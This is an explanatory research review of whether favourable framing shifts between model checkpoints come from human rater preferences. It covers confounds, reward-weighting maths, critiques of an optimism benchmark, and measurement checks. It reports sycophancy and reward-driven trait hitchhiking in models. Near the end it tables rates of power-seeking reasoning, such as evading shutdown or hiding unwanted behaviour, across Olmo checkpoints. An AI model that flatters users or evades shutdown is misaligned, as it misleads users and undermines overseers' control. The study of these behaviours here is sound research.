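# Confounds in attributing favourable framing shifts to human rater preferences

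## What the claim about raters says and what it takes to show it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can usually state one fact in several ways. If 90 in every 100 patients survive an operation, a model can tell a patient that 90% survive or that 10% die. These two sentences are a logically equivalent pair, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "90% survive" is the favourable frame, the wording that presents the fact in the better light.

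Suppose someone asks two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) the same question about this operation, a few thousand times each. The earlier checkpoint uses the favourable frame in half of its answers and the later one in three quarters. This is a framing shift, a change between two checkpoints in how often a model uses the favourable frame for the same facts.

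The rater explanation is that the framing shift arose because human raters preferred the favourable frame when content was equal. This is a reasonable guess, because developers pay raters to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more of what the raters liked. If the raters liked "90% survive" better than "10% die", training would have pushed the model towards the favourable frame. But many other things happen to a model between two checkpoints, and many of them could produce the same shift even if no rater preferred either frame.

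There is little direct evidence, because few researchers have measured framing shifts. Most of the relevant work concerns related behaviours, especially sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to the views or wishes the user has shown. Results about sycophancy may not apply to framing.

### What happens between two checkpoints

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it usually has several stages.

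In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from judgements of which answer is better. Some developers use those judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards high-scoring answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judgements come from humans. Other developers train on the judgements directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a rater checks the model's answers to problems such as sums or coding tasks with tests.

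Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because the institute published the training recipe. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* gives the order as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the same order for both the "Think" models, which reason at length before they answer, and the "Instruct" models. The data at each stage matter more here than the order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, describes the data. The Instruct model started from a checkpoint already trained to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models. Its own SFT stage added about 2.2 million examples, from sources that include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of answers, and a GPT model judged some of those pairs.

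An investigator who finds a framing shift between the Olmo 3 base model and the finished Instruct model and attributes it to human raters overlooks the several million answers the model was trained to imitate and a batch of judgements made by a machine. Post-training also does not shift every model in the same direction. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found that it made the probability estimates of Llama models more optimistic and those of Qwen models less optimistic, and they declined to attribute the difference to any particular RLHF design choice.

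### The links in the explanation

The rater explanation is really a chain of five claims.

1. When two answers have the same content, raters choose the one with the favourable frame more often than not.
2. The preference data record that lean.
3. The reward model learns from the data to give the favourable frame a higher score. (In DPO the language model takes up the lean directly.)
4. Optimisation against those scores makes the favourable frame more common.
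5. The new checkpoint shows the change when someone tests it.

The claim about raters holds only if all five are true. Evidence for one is useful but doesn't establish the others, and a study that shows only the last establishes only that there is something to explain.

People tend to assume that ratings record the raters' preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the field has put most of its effort into reward models and training algorithms and much less into asking whether this assumption is true. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In data on how harmful people found prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating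 by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

They also cite the classic finding that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead people to different choices. This supports the rater explanation only indirectly, because people in those experiments see only one wording and decide about a treatment, while a rater sees two answers side by side and decides which is better written or more helpful. Someone might be readier to accept surgery after reading the survival figure and still, as a rater, mark the answer with the mortality figure as franker. A small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues varied the wording of prompts, which 15 people rated for harm, but it did not include answers.

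The rater explanation requires only a slight, unreflective preference for the nicer-sounding sentence, provided that it points the same way across many comparisons. If raters have no view and choose at random, their choices cancel out and the reward model has nothing to learn from them.

### Where the rival explanations enter

The easiest errors to find are in the test itself, the last step in the chain. A script that counts the word "survive" will score an answer as favourable even if the next sentence gives the death rate. Or the investigator may have run the later checkpoint with a different system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. If that prompt asks for a reassuring manner, the answers really do differ, but training may not have caused the difference.

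Supervised examples can cause a favourable framing shift without rater preferences. If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly say "90% survive", the model will learn that framing before any rater has compared answers.

Other rival explanations concern how the preference judgements were made. Raters may have preferred an answer because it was longer, warmer in tone, or agreed with what the user seemed to hope. If such answers also tend to use the favourable frame, that frame will win more often in the preference data even though nobody was choosing between frames. The data may also reflect judgements other than the raters' own. Raters often work from written guidelines, and a guideline such as "avoid alarming the user" adds the developer's preference to the data. An AI judge, a language model that supplies preference judgements in place of a person, adds any biases it has.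 The reward model can also introduce an error of its own by scoring the favourable frame highly when the data don't support that score.

The remaining possible explanation is the optimisation itself. Training may have taught the model more about the operation or made it more confident, and a better-informed model may word its answer differently for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Training can also cause sharpening, in which a model becomes more consistent in choices it already leaned towards. A model that used the favourable frame 60% of the time might go to 80% because training made all its choices more consistent, without changing which way it leaned.

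These rival explanations differ in kind as well as in where they arise, and an investigator should handle each kind differently. The miscounting script introduces a measurement error. The model's framing did not change as reported, so there is no such change to attribute to raters or anyone else. A confound is another cause that would produce the same observed shift. A mediator is a step between the cause and its effect.

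Length can be a confound or a mediator, depending on the claim. Suppose raters like long answers whatever the wording, and long answers about surgery happen to favour the survival figure. Length is then a confound for the claim that raters preferred the favourable frame when content was equal. It is a mediator for the looser claim that raters' tastes of some sort caused the shift, because those tastes changed the framing by changing the length. An investigator should hold a confound fixed, since otherwise its effect is mistaken for the effect of raters' taste in frames, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect under study. If a study controls for length and finds no remaining shift, that is evidence against the narrow claim but not against the looser one. The narrow claim is the one at issue here, so it needs to include the words "when content was equal".

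### A trait can spread without anyone rewarding it

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show how this kind of confound works in reinforcement learning. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's foxes. Belyaev began breeding the foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

Their simplest experiment is a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of a reward, and either has or lacks a certain trait. The researchers varied the correlation between the trait and quality but kept the reward function the same in every run. Over 2,000 training updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. An observer who saw only the trait becoming more common would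 naturally conclude that the reward favoured it.

The next experiment was similar but used a real, though very small, language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it followed very few. (A random hint would be right 25% of the time, so following hints at that rate is no better than guessing.) The experiment tested sycophancy on arithmetic, so applying the result to framing is an inference. But it involved no human raters, and the model still acquired a habit that many people would attribute to raters' vanity.

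### The covariance result

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact account of what optimisation does to a behaviour once there is a reward. They assume that training maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger value of the parameter β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The well-known solution multiplies the starting probability of each possible answer to a prompt by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

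Now let g be any numerical measure of an answer that stays within fixed bounds. For framing, g could be 1 if the answer uses the favourable frame and 0 if it does not. The theorem is:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken under the starting model, and the theorem applies to each prompt separately. The new average of g is the old average of g × e^(βr) divided by Z, where Z is the old average of e^(βr). Subtracting the old average of g and putting everything over Z makes the numerator the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of g and e^(βr). A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model already gives, those that show the behaviour tend to have larger reward weights, e^(βr).

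For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of answers with the favourable frame, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the rest.

The result rests on heavy idealisation. It assumes that training can set the probability of every answer freely and reach the exact optimum, whereas a real training run adjusts the weights of a network of limited capacity and may stop before the optimum. To trace the reward back to raters, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. Their cleanest theorem also requires the raters' choices to fit the statistical model that the reward model uses. They note that real systems depart from all of these assumptions, which could change the predicted effect.

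The paper proves the theorem for any bounded behaviour but applies it to sycophancy, and its measurements of reward models all concern agreement with users' mistaken beliefs. The algebra also applies to framing, but the finding that actual reward models often favour agreement does not show that they favour "90% survive", which would have to be measured separately.

Their analysis implies that only comparisons between an answer with the behaviour and an answer without it can create a reward gap between the two groups. Applied to framing, this means a data set of a million comparisons could have almost no bearing on frames if few of them compare a favourable wording with an unfavourable one.

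Soubki and colleagues derive a closely related result from the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. For any trait that can be measured from the answer alone, the change over one training update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each answer's probability. If that factor is e^(βr)/Z, the result is the formula above. They describe their equation as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints, and that description fits both results. Neither result depends on why an answer earned its reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another framework, intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

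### A worked example

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in frame, and choose the favourably framed one 60% of the time. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two answers' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first over the second. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the favourable frame adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the reward.

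Suppose the starting model uses the favourable frame in 50% of its answers. At β = 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of that frame by 1.5, which raises its share to 60% and matches the raters' preference. At β = 3, the multiplier is 1.5 cubed, or 3.375, and the share rises to about 77%. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model.

The size of the shift is a poor guide to the strength of the lean, though. If the starting model had used the favourable frame in only 10% of answers, its rate would have risen to about 27% with the same raters and β = 3. That is a rise of 17 points, compared with 27 for the other model. A model that never used the frame would not have shifted, since p(1 − p) would be zero.

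Average rewards can also mislead. Suppose every unfavourable answer scores 0, nine in ten favourable answers score −0.2, and the tenth scores 1. The favourable answers average −0.08, so they are worse on average. With weak optimisation (β = 0.5), their share falls from 50% to 49.5%. At β = 3 it rises to about 71%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few that score very well. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the average gap determines the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak.

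The same shift would occur if the reward did not depend on framing but instead added 0.405 for every extra 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the favourable answers were 100 tokens longer than the others. They might be longer because a model that opens with survival tends to go on to recovery times. Their reward would again be 0.405 higher, so their share would again rise from 50% to 60% at β = 1 and to about 77% at β = 3. The two causes produce the same shift for any starting share and any β, because the formula contains the reward but not the reasons for it.

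The match extends to the preference data as well as the checkpoints. If raters' choices follow this reward, they too will pick the favourable answer 60% of the time when they compare answers as the model wrote them. Finding that favourable frames win 60% of comparisons therefore would not settle whether raters prefer favourable framing. A mixed reward of 0.2 for the frame and 0.205 for the length also gives the same 60% and the same shift.

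The two causes lead to different choices only when frame and length vary separately. If the answers in each pair are equal in length, raters will still choose the favourable frame 60% of the time under the first cause, but will split evenly under the second. One way to make such pairs is with counterfactual rewrites, which are copies of an answer with one attribute changed and everything else kept as constant as possible. Answers of equal length may still differ in tone, agreement with the user, or anything else that tends to accompany the favourable frame, so the same reasoning applies to those attributes.

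## Checking that the framing really became more favourable

An investigator should confirm that the framing became more favourable before looking for the cause. A test can show a shift even if the framing hasn't changed, because the later checkpoint gives higher numbers in general or because a script can parse more of its answers.

### OptimismBench

OptimismBench comes close to testing this, because it compares base and post-trained versions of the same models and looks for a tilt towards good outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios on topics such as exams, small businesses and health habits. In one of them, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates, from 0 to 100, the probability that the student passes and, in a separate query, the probability that the student does not pass. The two answers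 should add up to 100, and the researchers define Skew as the amount by which the total exceeds 100. They call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

Of the 16 chat models in the main comparison, 14 had a positive Skew, from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had a negative Skew. The contrast between Llama and Qwen described earlier comes from a second comparison, of eleven base models with their chat versions. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It rose by 53.5 points in the single Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 in the single Mistral pair. Even if the score were sound, these figures would not show which stage of post-training caused the changes.

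Applying the results to framing is an inference, because giving the student a 70% chance is a judgement about the student, while writing "90% survive" is a choice of wording for a known fact. OptimismBench includes 15 control items that state the fact, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and Skew was zero. But these items ask only for a number, so the models could not choose a frame.

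Cho and Koshiyama checked whether their results depended on the set-up:

- They tried three versions of the system prompt, and the direction of Skew stayed the same in all six combinations of model and task.
- They raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0.7 to 1.0. Skew moved by at most 0.8 points in four models.
- They changed "a person" to "you" or "your friend", which changed the results of two models by less than 2 points. They take this as evidence against sycophancy.
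- They warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, but the direction of its Skew did not change.

These checks make it unlikely that the chat models' scores come from one odd prompt or setting. But the researchers ran them only on chat models, and the claim about post-training depends equally on the base models' scores.

The base models also gave many answers that couldn't be read. The researchers asked for answers in JSON, a structured format, but their program could read only 58–63% of those from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and about 11% from the Mistral base model. If a program can read 60% of the answers to a question, and those average 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, the average of all the answers could be anywhere from 30 to 70. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller, and Cho and Koshiyama report that the Llama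 failures were equally common for good and bad outcomes. In the two smaller Llama pairs, at least 91% of answers were readable, and Skew still rose by 40.9 and 25.1 points. The direction of the Llama result therefore doesn't depend on the missing answers, but we can learn very little from the Mistral result.

### Why a higher Skew need not mean more optimism

The more serious problem is the score itself. The paper defines it as:

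Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Removing the brackets gives:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Skew rises by ten whether a model adds ten points to its estimated chance of success or to its estimated chance of failure. A model that starts giving high numbers in answer to both questions will therefore look more optimistic.

Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives success 55 and failure 45. The table shows two possible later checkpoints.

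| Checkpoint | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 55 | 45 | 0 | +10 |
| Later, case A | 70 | 50 | +20 | +20 |
| Later, case B | 50 | 70 | +20 | −20 |

Skew rises from 0 to 20 in both cases, but the change in the difference between the model's two answers distinguishes them. The difference rises by 10 points in case A, where the answers become more hopeful, and falls by 30 points in case B, where they now rate failure as more likely than success.

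Skew can also miss a real change. If a model goes from 50/50 to 80/20, it has become far more optimistic, but its answers still add up to 100, so its Skew is still zero.

The paper's appendices confirm that Cho and Koshiyama calculated the score this way. In their example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. They score this pair at −8 and call it pessimistic, even though the model gave passing more than three times the probability of failing. The example in their abstract, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, would score −15. When choosing scenarios, they also treated a total far from 100 as a sign that the two questions might be worded asymmetrically, so they used the same quantity to check wording and to measure optimism.

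They do recognise part of the problem, describing GPT-5.4-mini's positive score as joint inflation rather than directional optimism. They also report the average answer to each question for six models, so readers can calculate the difference.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
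| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Skew classifies Haiku as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, yet both rated failure about six points more likely than success. It also classifies Gemini Pro 3.1 as optimistic, although that model rated failure above success by the largest margin of the six models.

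The total is useful for checking a single model because nobody knows the true chance that the imaginary student passes. A difference of −6 might be correct, but a total of 113 must be wrong. When comparing two checkpoints on the same scenarios, the true chance is the same for both, so a change in the difference shows which way the model moved. It doesn't show whether the later checkpoint moved because of rater preferences, because it knows more about exams, or because sharpening pushed answers that were already above 50 further up.

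For the eleven base-and-chat pairs, the paper gives only Skew, so a reader cannot calculate the change in the difference. Some of the shifts in Skew look very much like changes in how the models use numbers. The Gemma chat model's Skew of +36.0 means its answers averaged 68 across both questions, compared with about 41 for the base model. In Qwen3-14B, the average total went from 116.1 to 99.9, as one would expect if post-training had simply made the model more consistent. The opposite shifts in Llama and Qwen are decent evidence that post-training changed the two families' numbers in different ways, but they do not establish that one family became more optimistic and the other less. Cho and Koshiyama say they have released all the responses, so someone could settle this by calculating the difference for each pair.

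Other research suggests this worry is realistic. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they attach to words like "likely" and "unlikely". They used the same formula as Skew but treated it as a measure of consistency, and they note that it cannot show which of the two words is off or in which direction. In earlier surveys of people, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 15 points less than 100. The models' averages fell only 4.3 points short, because the models gave both words higher numbers than people did. Read as Skew, this would make the models more optimistic than people, although part of the difference comes from "unlikely".

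Totals also miss 100% when optimism is an unlikely cause. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked a Gemma chat model about dice, for example the chance of rolling a 5 and, separately, the chance of rolling anything else. The sum of the two answers was off from 100% by 13 percentage points on average. Zhu and colleagues ignored whether each total was too high or too low, so this figure isn't directly comparable with an average Skew, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. The answers became significantly more consistent when they put both questions in one prompt and let the model reason first.

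Post-training can also change which numbers a model tends to write. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions for a random number. When the range was 1 to 30, the typical base model chose 10 or 20 about as often as chance would predict, while the typical tuned model chose them at about 6% of that rate. The numbers changed even though the task involved no hopes or fears. The link to OptimismBench is an inference, because picking a random number isn't the same task as estimating a probability.

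A direct count of frames can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the survival rate appears in 50% of answers from the earlier checkpoint and 75% from the later one, while the death rate appears in 40% and then 65%. An investigator who counts only survival rates will report a favourable shift of 25 points. But the gap between the two rates is 10 points at both checkpoints, because both figures became more common by the same amount.

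### Evidence that post-training makes wording flatter

Some research on summaries suggests that preference training makes wording more neutral rather than more favourable. This research measures sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. Applying it to framing is again an inference, because a neutral-sounding sentence can still use an unfavourable frame such as "10% die".

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They used a classifier to score the sentiment of the summaries each model wrote after SFT and after RLHF. They report that RLHF reduced the variance of these scores by 30–40%. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral.

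Variance measures how spread out the scores are, but doesn't show whether they rose or fell. Suppose four summaries have sentiment scores of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment. Their average is 0 and their variance is 0.20. If training halves every score, the variance falls to 0.05 and the average stays at 0. If training halves every score and then adds 0.5, the variance also falls to 0.05, but the average rises to 0.5 and all four summaries become positive. Checking whether the summaries became more favourable therefore requires the average score before and after training as well as the variance.

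Krasitskii and colleagues explain the lower variance by concluding that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is the main reason the summaries became neutral. This is puzzling because the penalty usually discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, here the SFT model, yet variance fell further below the SFT value as the penalty grew stronger. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Variance was 0.210 after SFT. After RLHF it was 0.184 with the weakest penalty (a 12% fall), 0.121 with a medium one (42%) and 0.073 with the strongest (65%).

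In these results, a stronger penalty goes with a variance further from 0.210, the opposite of what one would expect. The penalty exists to keep the model close to the SFT model, so a strong enough penalty should keep the variance close to 0.210. The relationship need not be smooth, since a moderate penalty might change which kinds of summary do best. But a penalty for leaving the SFT model does not itself move the model away from it, so the original push towards neutral wording must have come from something else, such as the reward model or a fault in the training run.

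Krasitskii and colleagues support their conclusion by dividing the training signal on emotional words among its components, and they report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression. Their table doesn't support this reading, because each component's positive and negative shares add up to 1, with 0.18 and 0.82 for the penalty and 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward model. The 82% therefore appears to be the negative share of the penalty's own contribution rather than the penalty's share of all the suppression. In a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), they put the penalty's share at 62% and the reward's at 28%.

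Their better evidence is an experiment that weakened the penalty for emotional words only, which raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. The penalty does seem to have mattered in their set-up, but it is unclear why the penalty moved the model away from the SFT model. These results don't rule out the raters as the cause, since the reward model could still have started the change.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, do report which way the framing changed. They had four chat models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, and an AI model classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2–7.4% of summaries from three models and 21.2% of those from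 the fourth, Phi-3-mini. With interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral (8.9–13.1%), followed by neutral to negative (7.3–8.6%).

Adding up all the changes in each direction gives the following percentages of summaries.

| Model | Reviews: more favourable | Reviews: less favourable | Interviews: more favourable | Interviews: less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
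| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct | 10.7 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 |

Apart from Phi-3-mini on reviews, the rates of shifts in the two directions are fairly close. There is no sign here of a general lean towards favourable wording, and the balance depends on the material. If models mostly make what they read more neutral, their summaries will make praise sound less favourable and bad news sound more favourable. An investigator who tested only bad news, such as deaths from surgery, could mistake this effect for a general favourable shift.

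Alessa and colleagues compared summaries with their sources but did not test any base models, so they did not measure the effect of post-training. A summary can also change sentiment by leaving out content, without changing the frame. In their example, the summary of a mixed tablet review became negative because it dropped much of the praise.

Classifier errors may also account for some of the changes. The classifier agreed with reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, its labels would differ in up to about 15% of cases even if no sentiment had changed. Three of the models had total change rates of 14.5–16.0% on reviews. The classifier probably produced fewer false changes than this, because star ratings don't always match what reviewers write, and a text that is hard to classify will often have a summary that is hard in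 the same way. Still, small differences in the table are weak evidence.

### Checks on the test itself

An investigator can rule out most measurement errors before studying training at all.

A model can appear to prefer positive answers when it actually prefers the letter attached to them. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a Llama 2 chat model whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got 100% of the positive snippets right but only 15% of the negative ones. When they swapped the labels, the model leaned towards "(B) Negative", and when they also changed the order of the options, it still preferred B. With the letters P and N instead, it got 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones right. If a framing test offers two wordings as options, each should appear equally often in each position and under each label.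 The options given to any AI model that classifies the answers should be balanced in the same way, and people should check a sample of its classifications.

The numbers also need to be swapped, so that the bad outcome is sometimes the more likely one. A model that tends to state the larger figure will say "90% survive" about a safe operation and "90% die" about a dangerous one. If a test uses only safe operations, this tendency will look like a preference for favourable frames.

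Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so comparing one with a chat model can measure how well each model follows instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) therefore gives the base model three example questions and answers first. In a framing test, those examples must not favour either frame, or the base model may copy that preference. In the same study, a tuned model's average result also changed when the researchers replaced the usual chat format with the base model's format, so it is worth testing the later checkpoint in both.

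In preliminary trials, Petridis and colleagues found that models asked for numbers sometimes reversed the scale, using higher numbers for less likely events. This reversal flips the sign of both Skew and the difference. Petridis and colleagues therefore explained in the prompt what 0, 50 and 100 meant.

Including or excluding unreadable answers can change a result considerably. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to choose between options A and B in an imaginary vote. In one version of the prompt, Claude models chose B 200 times, never chose A, and gave 80 answers that did not comply. The rate for B is 71% if the total includes those 80 answers and 100% if it doesn't. If the share of unreadable answers differs between two checkpoints, that difference can create a shift under either method. An investigator should report the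 share for each checkpoint and calculate the result both ways.

Ansari measured the probability of a readable answer directly, and ignored a model's choice of numbers when that probability was below 10%. The Qwen3 models would have failed this test in their default mode because they begin with a block of reasoning and almost never open with a bare number, so Ansari had to switch the reasoning off.

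Investigators may also exclude readable answers. Cho and Koshiyama left out every answer of exactly 50, which made up 2–30% of answers depending on the model. Including them changed the chat models' Skew by no more than 1.3 points. In a framing test, answers that give both the survival rate and the death rate are hard to classify, so the investigator should decide how to count them before looking at the results.

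**Repeated sampling.** A model can word the same fact differently each time, so one answer per question isn't enough. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, averaged five answers to each question, and Wang and Zhang collected 20 per prompt from each model. Even 20 is few for a single question. If a model uses the favourable frame half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 answers and about 3 with 1,000. A test also needs many different facts, because differences between scenarios accounted for about a quarter of the variation in Skew in OptimismBench.

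Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token, does not solve this. Ansari ran the same models at this setting on two machines that rounded numbers differently, and the top answers differed between the machines in 6.4% of conditions, so both checkpoints should run on the same hardware and software. Where the model's weights are available, an investigator can instead calculate the exact probability of each wording, as Ansari did for numbers. That removes sampling error but covers only the wordings on the investigator's list.

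**A human check of equivalence.** Two wordings that look equivalent may not be. In Wang and Zhang's main finding, models chose B in 4.3% of trials under one prompt and 68.8% under another, which Wang and Zhang describe as logically equivalent. In the first prompt, people who choose B die if fewer than 50% of people choose it. The second gives the outcome if a majority chooses A or a majority chooses B, but not if there is an exact tie. This omission probably doesn't explain the 64.5-point difference, but it means the prompts are not strictly equivalent.

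Small additions can also have large effects. In OptimismBench, one extra sentence of encouraging context raised estimates by 13–15 points. At least one person who did not write the test should therefore read each pair and look for a case in which one sentence is true and the other false. The pair "90% survive the operation" and "10% die within a year" would fail this check, because a patient can survive the operation and die six months later.

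## Finding the training stage and tracing frames to supervised examples

Once an investigator is confident that the framing changed, the next step is to find the training stage at which it changed. If the model already used the favourable frame more often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than the base model did, raters' later judgements of its answers cannot explain that part of the shift. An investigator who has the checkpoints between the base model and the finished one can check this without any new training.

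Most developers do not release those checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does for its OLMo models and for Tülu 3, a family it built by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, Ai2 released checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final stage. For Olmo 3, it also released checkpoints from partway through RLVR.

### Measuring the same items at every checkpoint

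The investigator asks every checkpoint about the same facts, with the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules, and records the share of favourable frames at each. The classifier that labels the frames also has to stay the same, because retraining it for each checkpoint could change the measured trajectory. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracked several open models with probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. During post-training, a probe fitted once and reused gave a different trajectory from one refitted at every checkpoint.

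Refusals need to be analysed separately. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* tracked the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests.

The same thing could happen with frames. Suppose the earlier checkpoint answers 60 of 100 medical questions and uses the favourable frame in 30 of those answers, or 50%. The later checkpoint answers all 100. It gives the same answers to the original 60, word for word, but uses the favourable frame in 32 of its answers to the 40 questions the earlier checkpoint refused. Its rate is 62%, although no answer changed on the questions both checkpoints answered. The investigator should therefore also report the rate for those shared questions alone.

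### What a two-point comparison can hide

Many studies compare only a base model with its finished chat version. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) makes this comparison for em dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 per 1,000 words and the instruction-tuned version produced none, which Freeburg attributes to Meta's RLHF. But the instruction-tuned version also went through SFT, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

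*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 tasks. The tasks look for reasoning associated with power-seeking, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, so they don't measure framing. The results are relevant here because the way they vary across checkpoints shows how much can change during training.

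| Checkpoint | Tasks showing the behaviour (of 76) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Someone who compared only the SFT and DPO checkpoints would conclude that post-training raises the behaviour by 13 points, while someone who compared only the SFT checkpoint and the final release would conclude that it lowers the behaviour by 13 points. Both differences are calculated correctly, but neither comparison shows that the behaviour rose between SFT and DPO and then fell below its SFT level by the final release.

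The individual steps are less certain than the overall shape. Between SFT and DPO, the behaviour appeared on 18 tasks and disappeared from 8. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the rise during DPO could be luck. The peak at step 200 is also suspect, because it is the highest of many noisy readings and the rate 25 steps earlier was 12 points lower. The later fall is better supported. Between SFT and the final release, the behaviour disappeared from 13 tasks and appeared on 3, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32B version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

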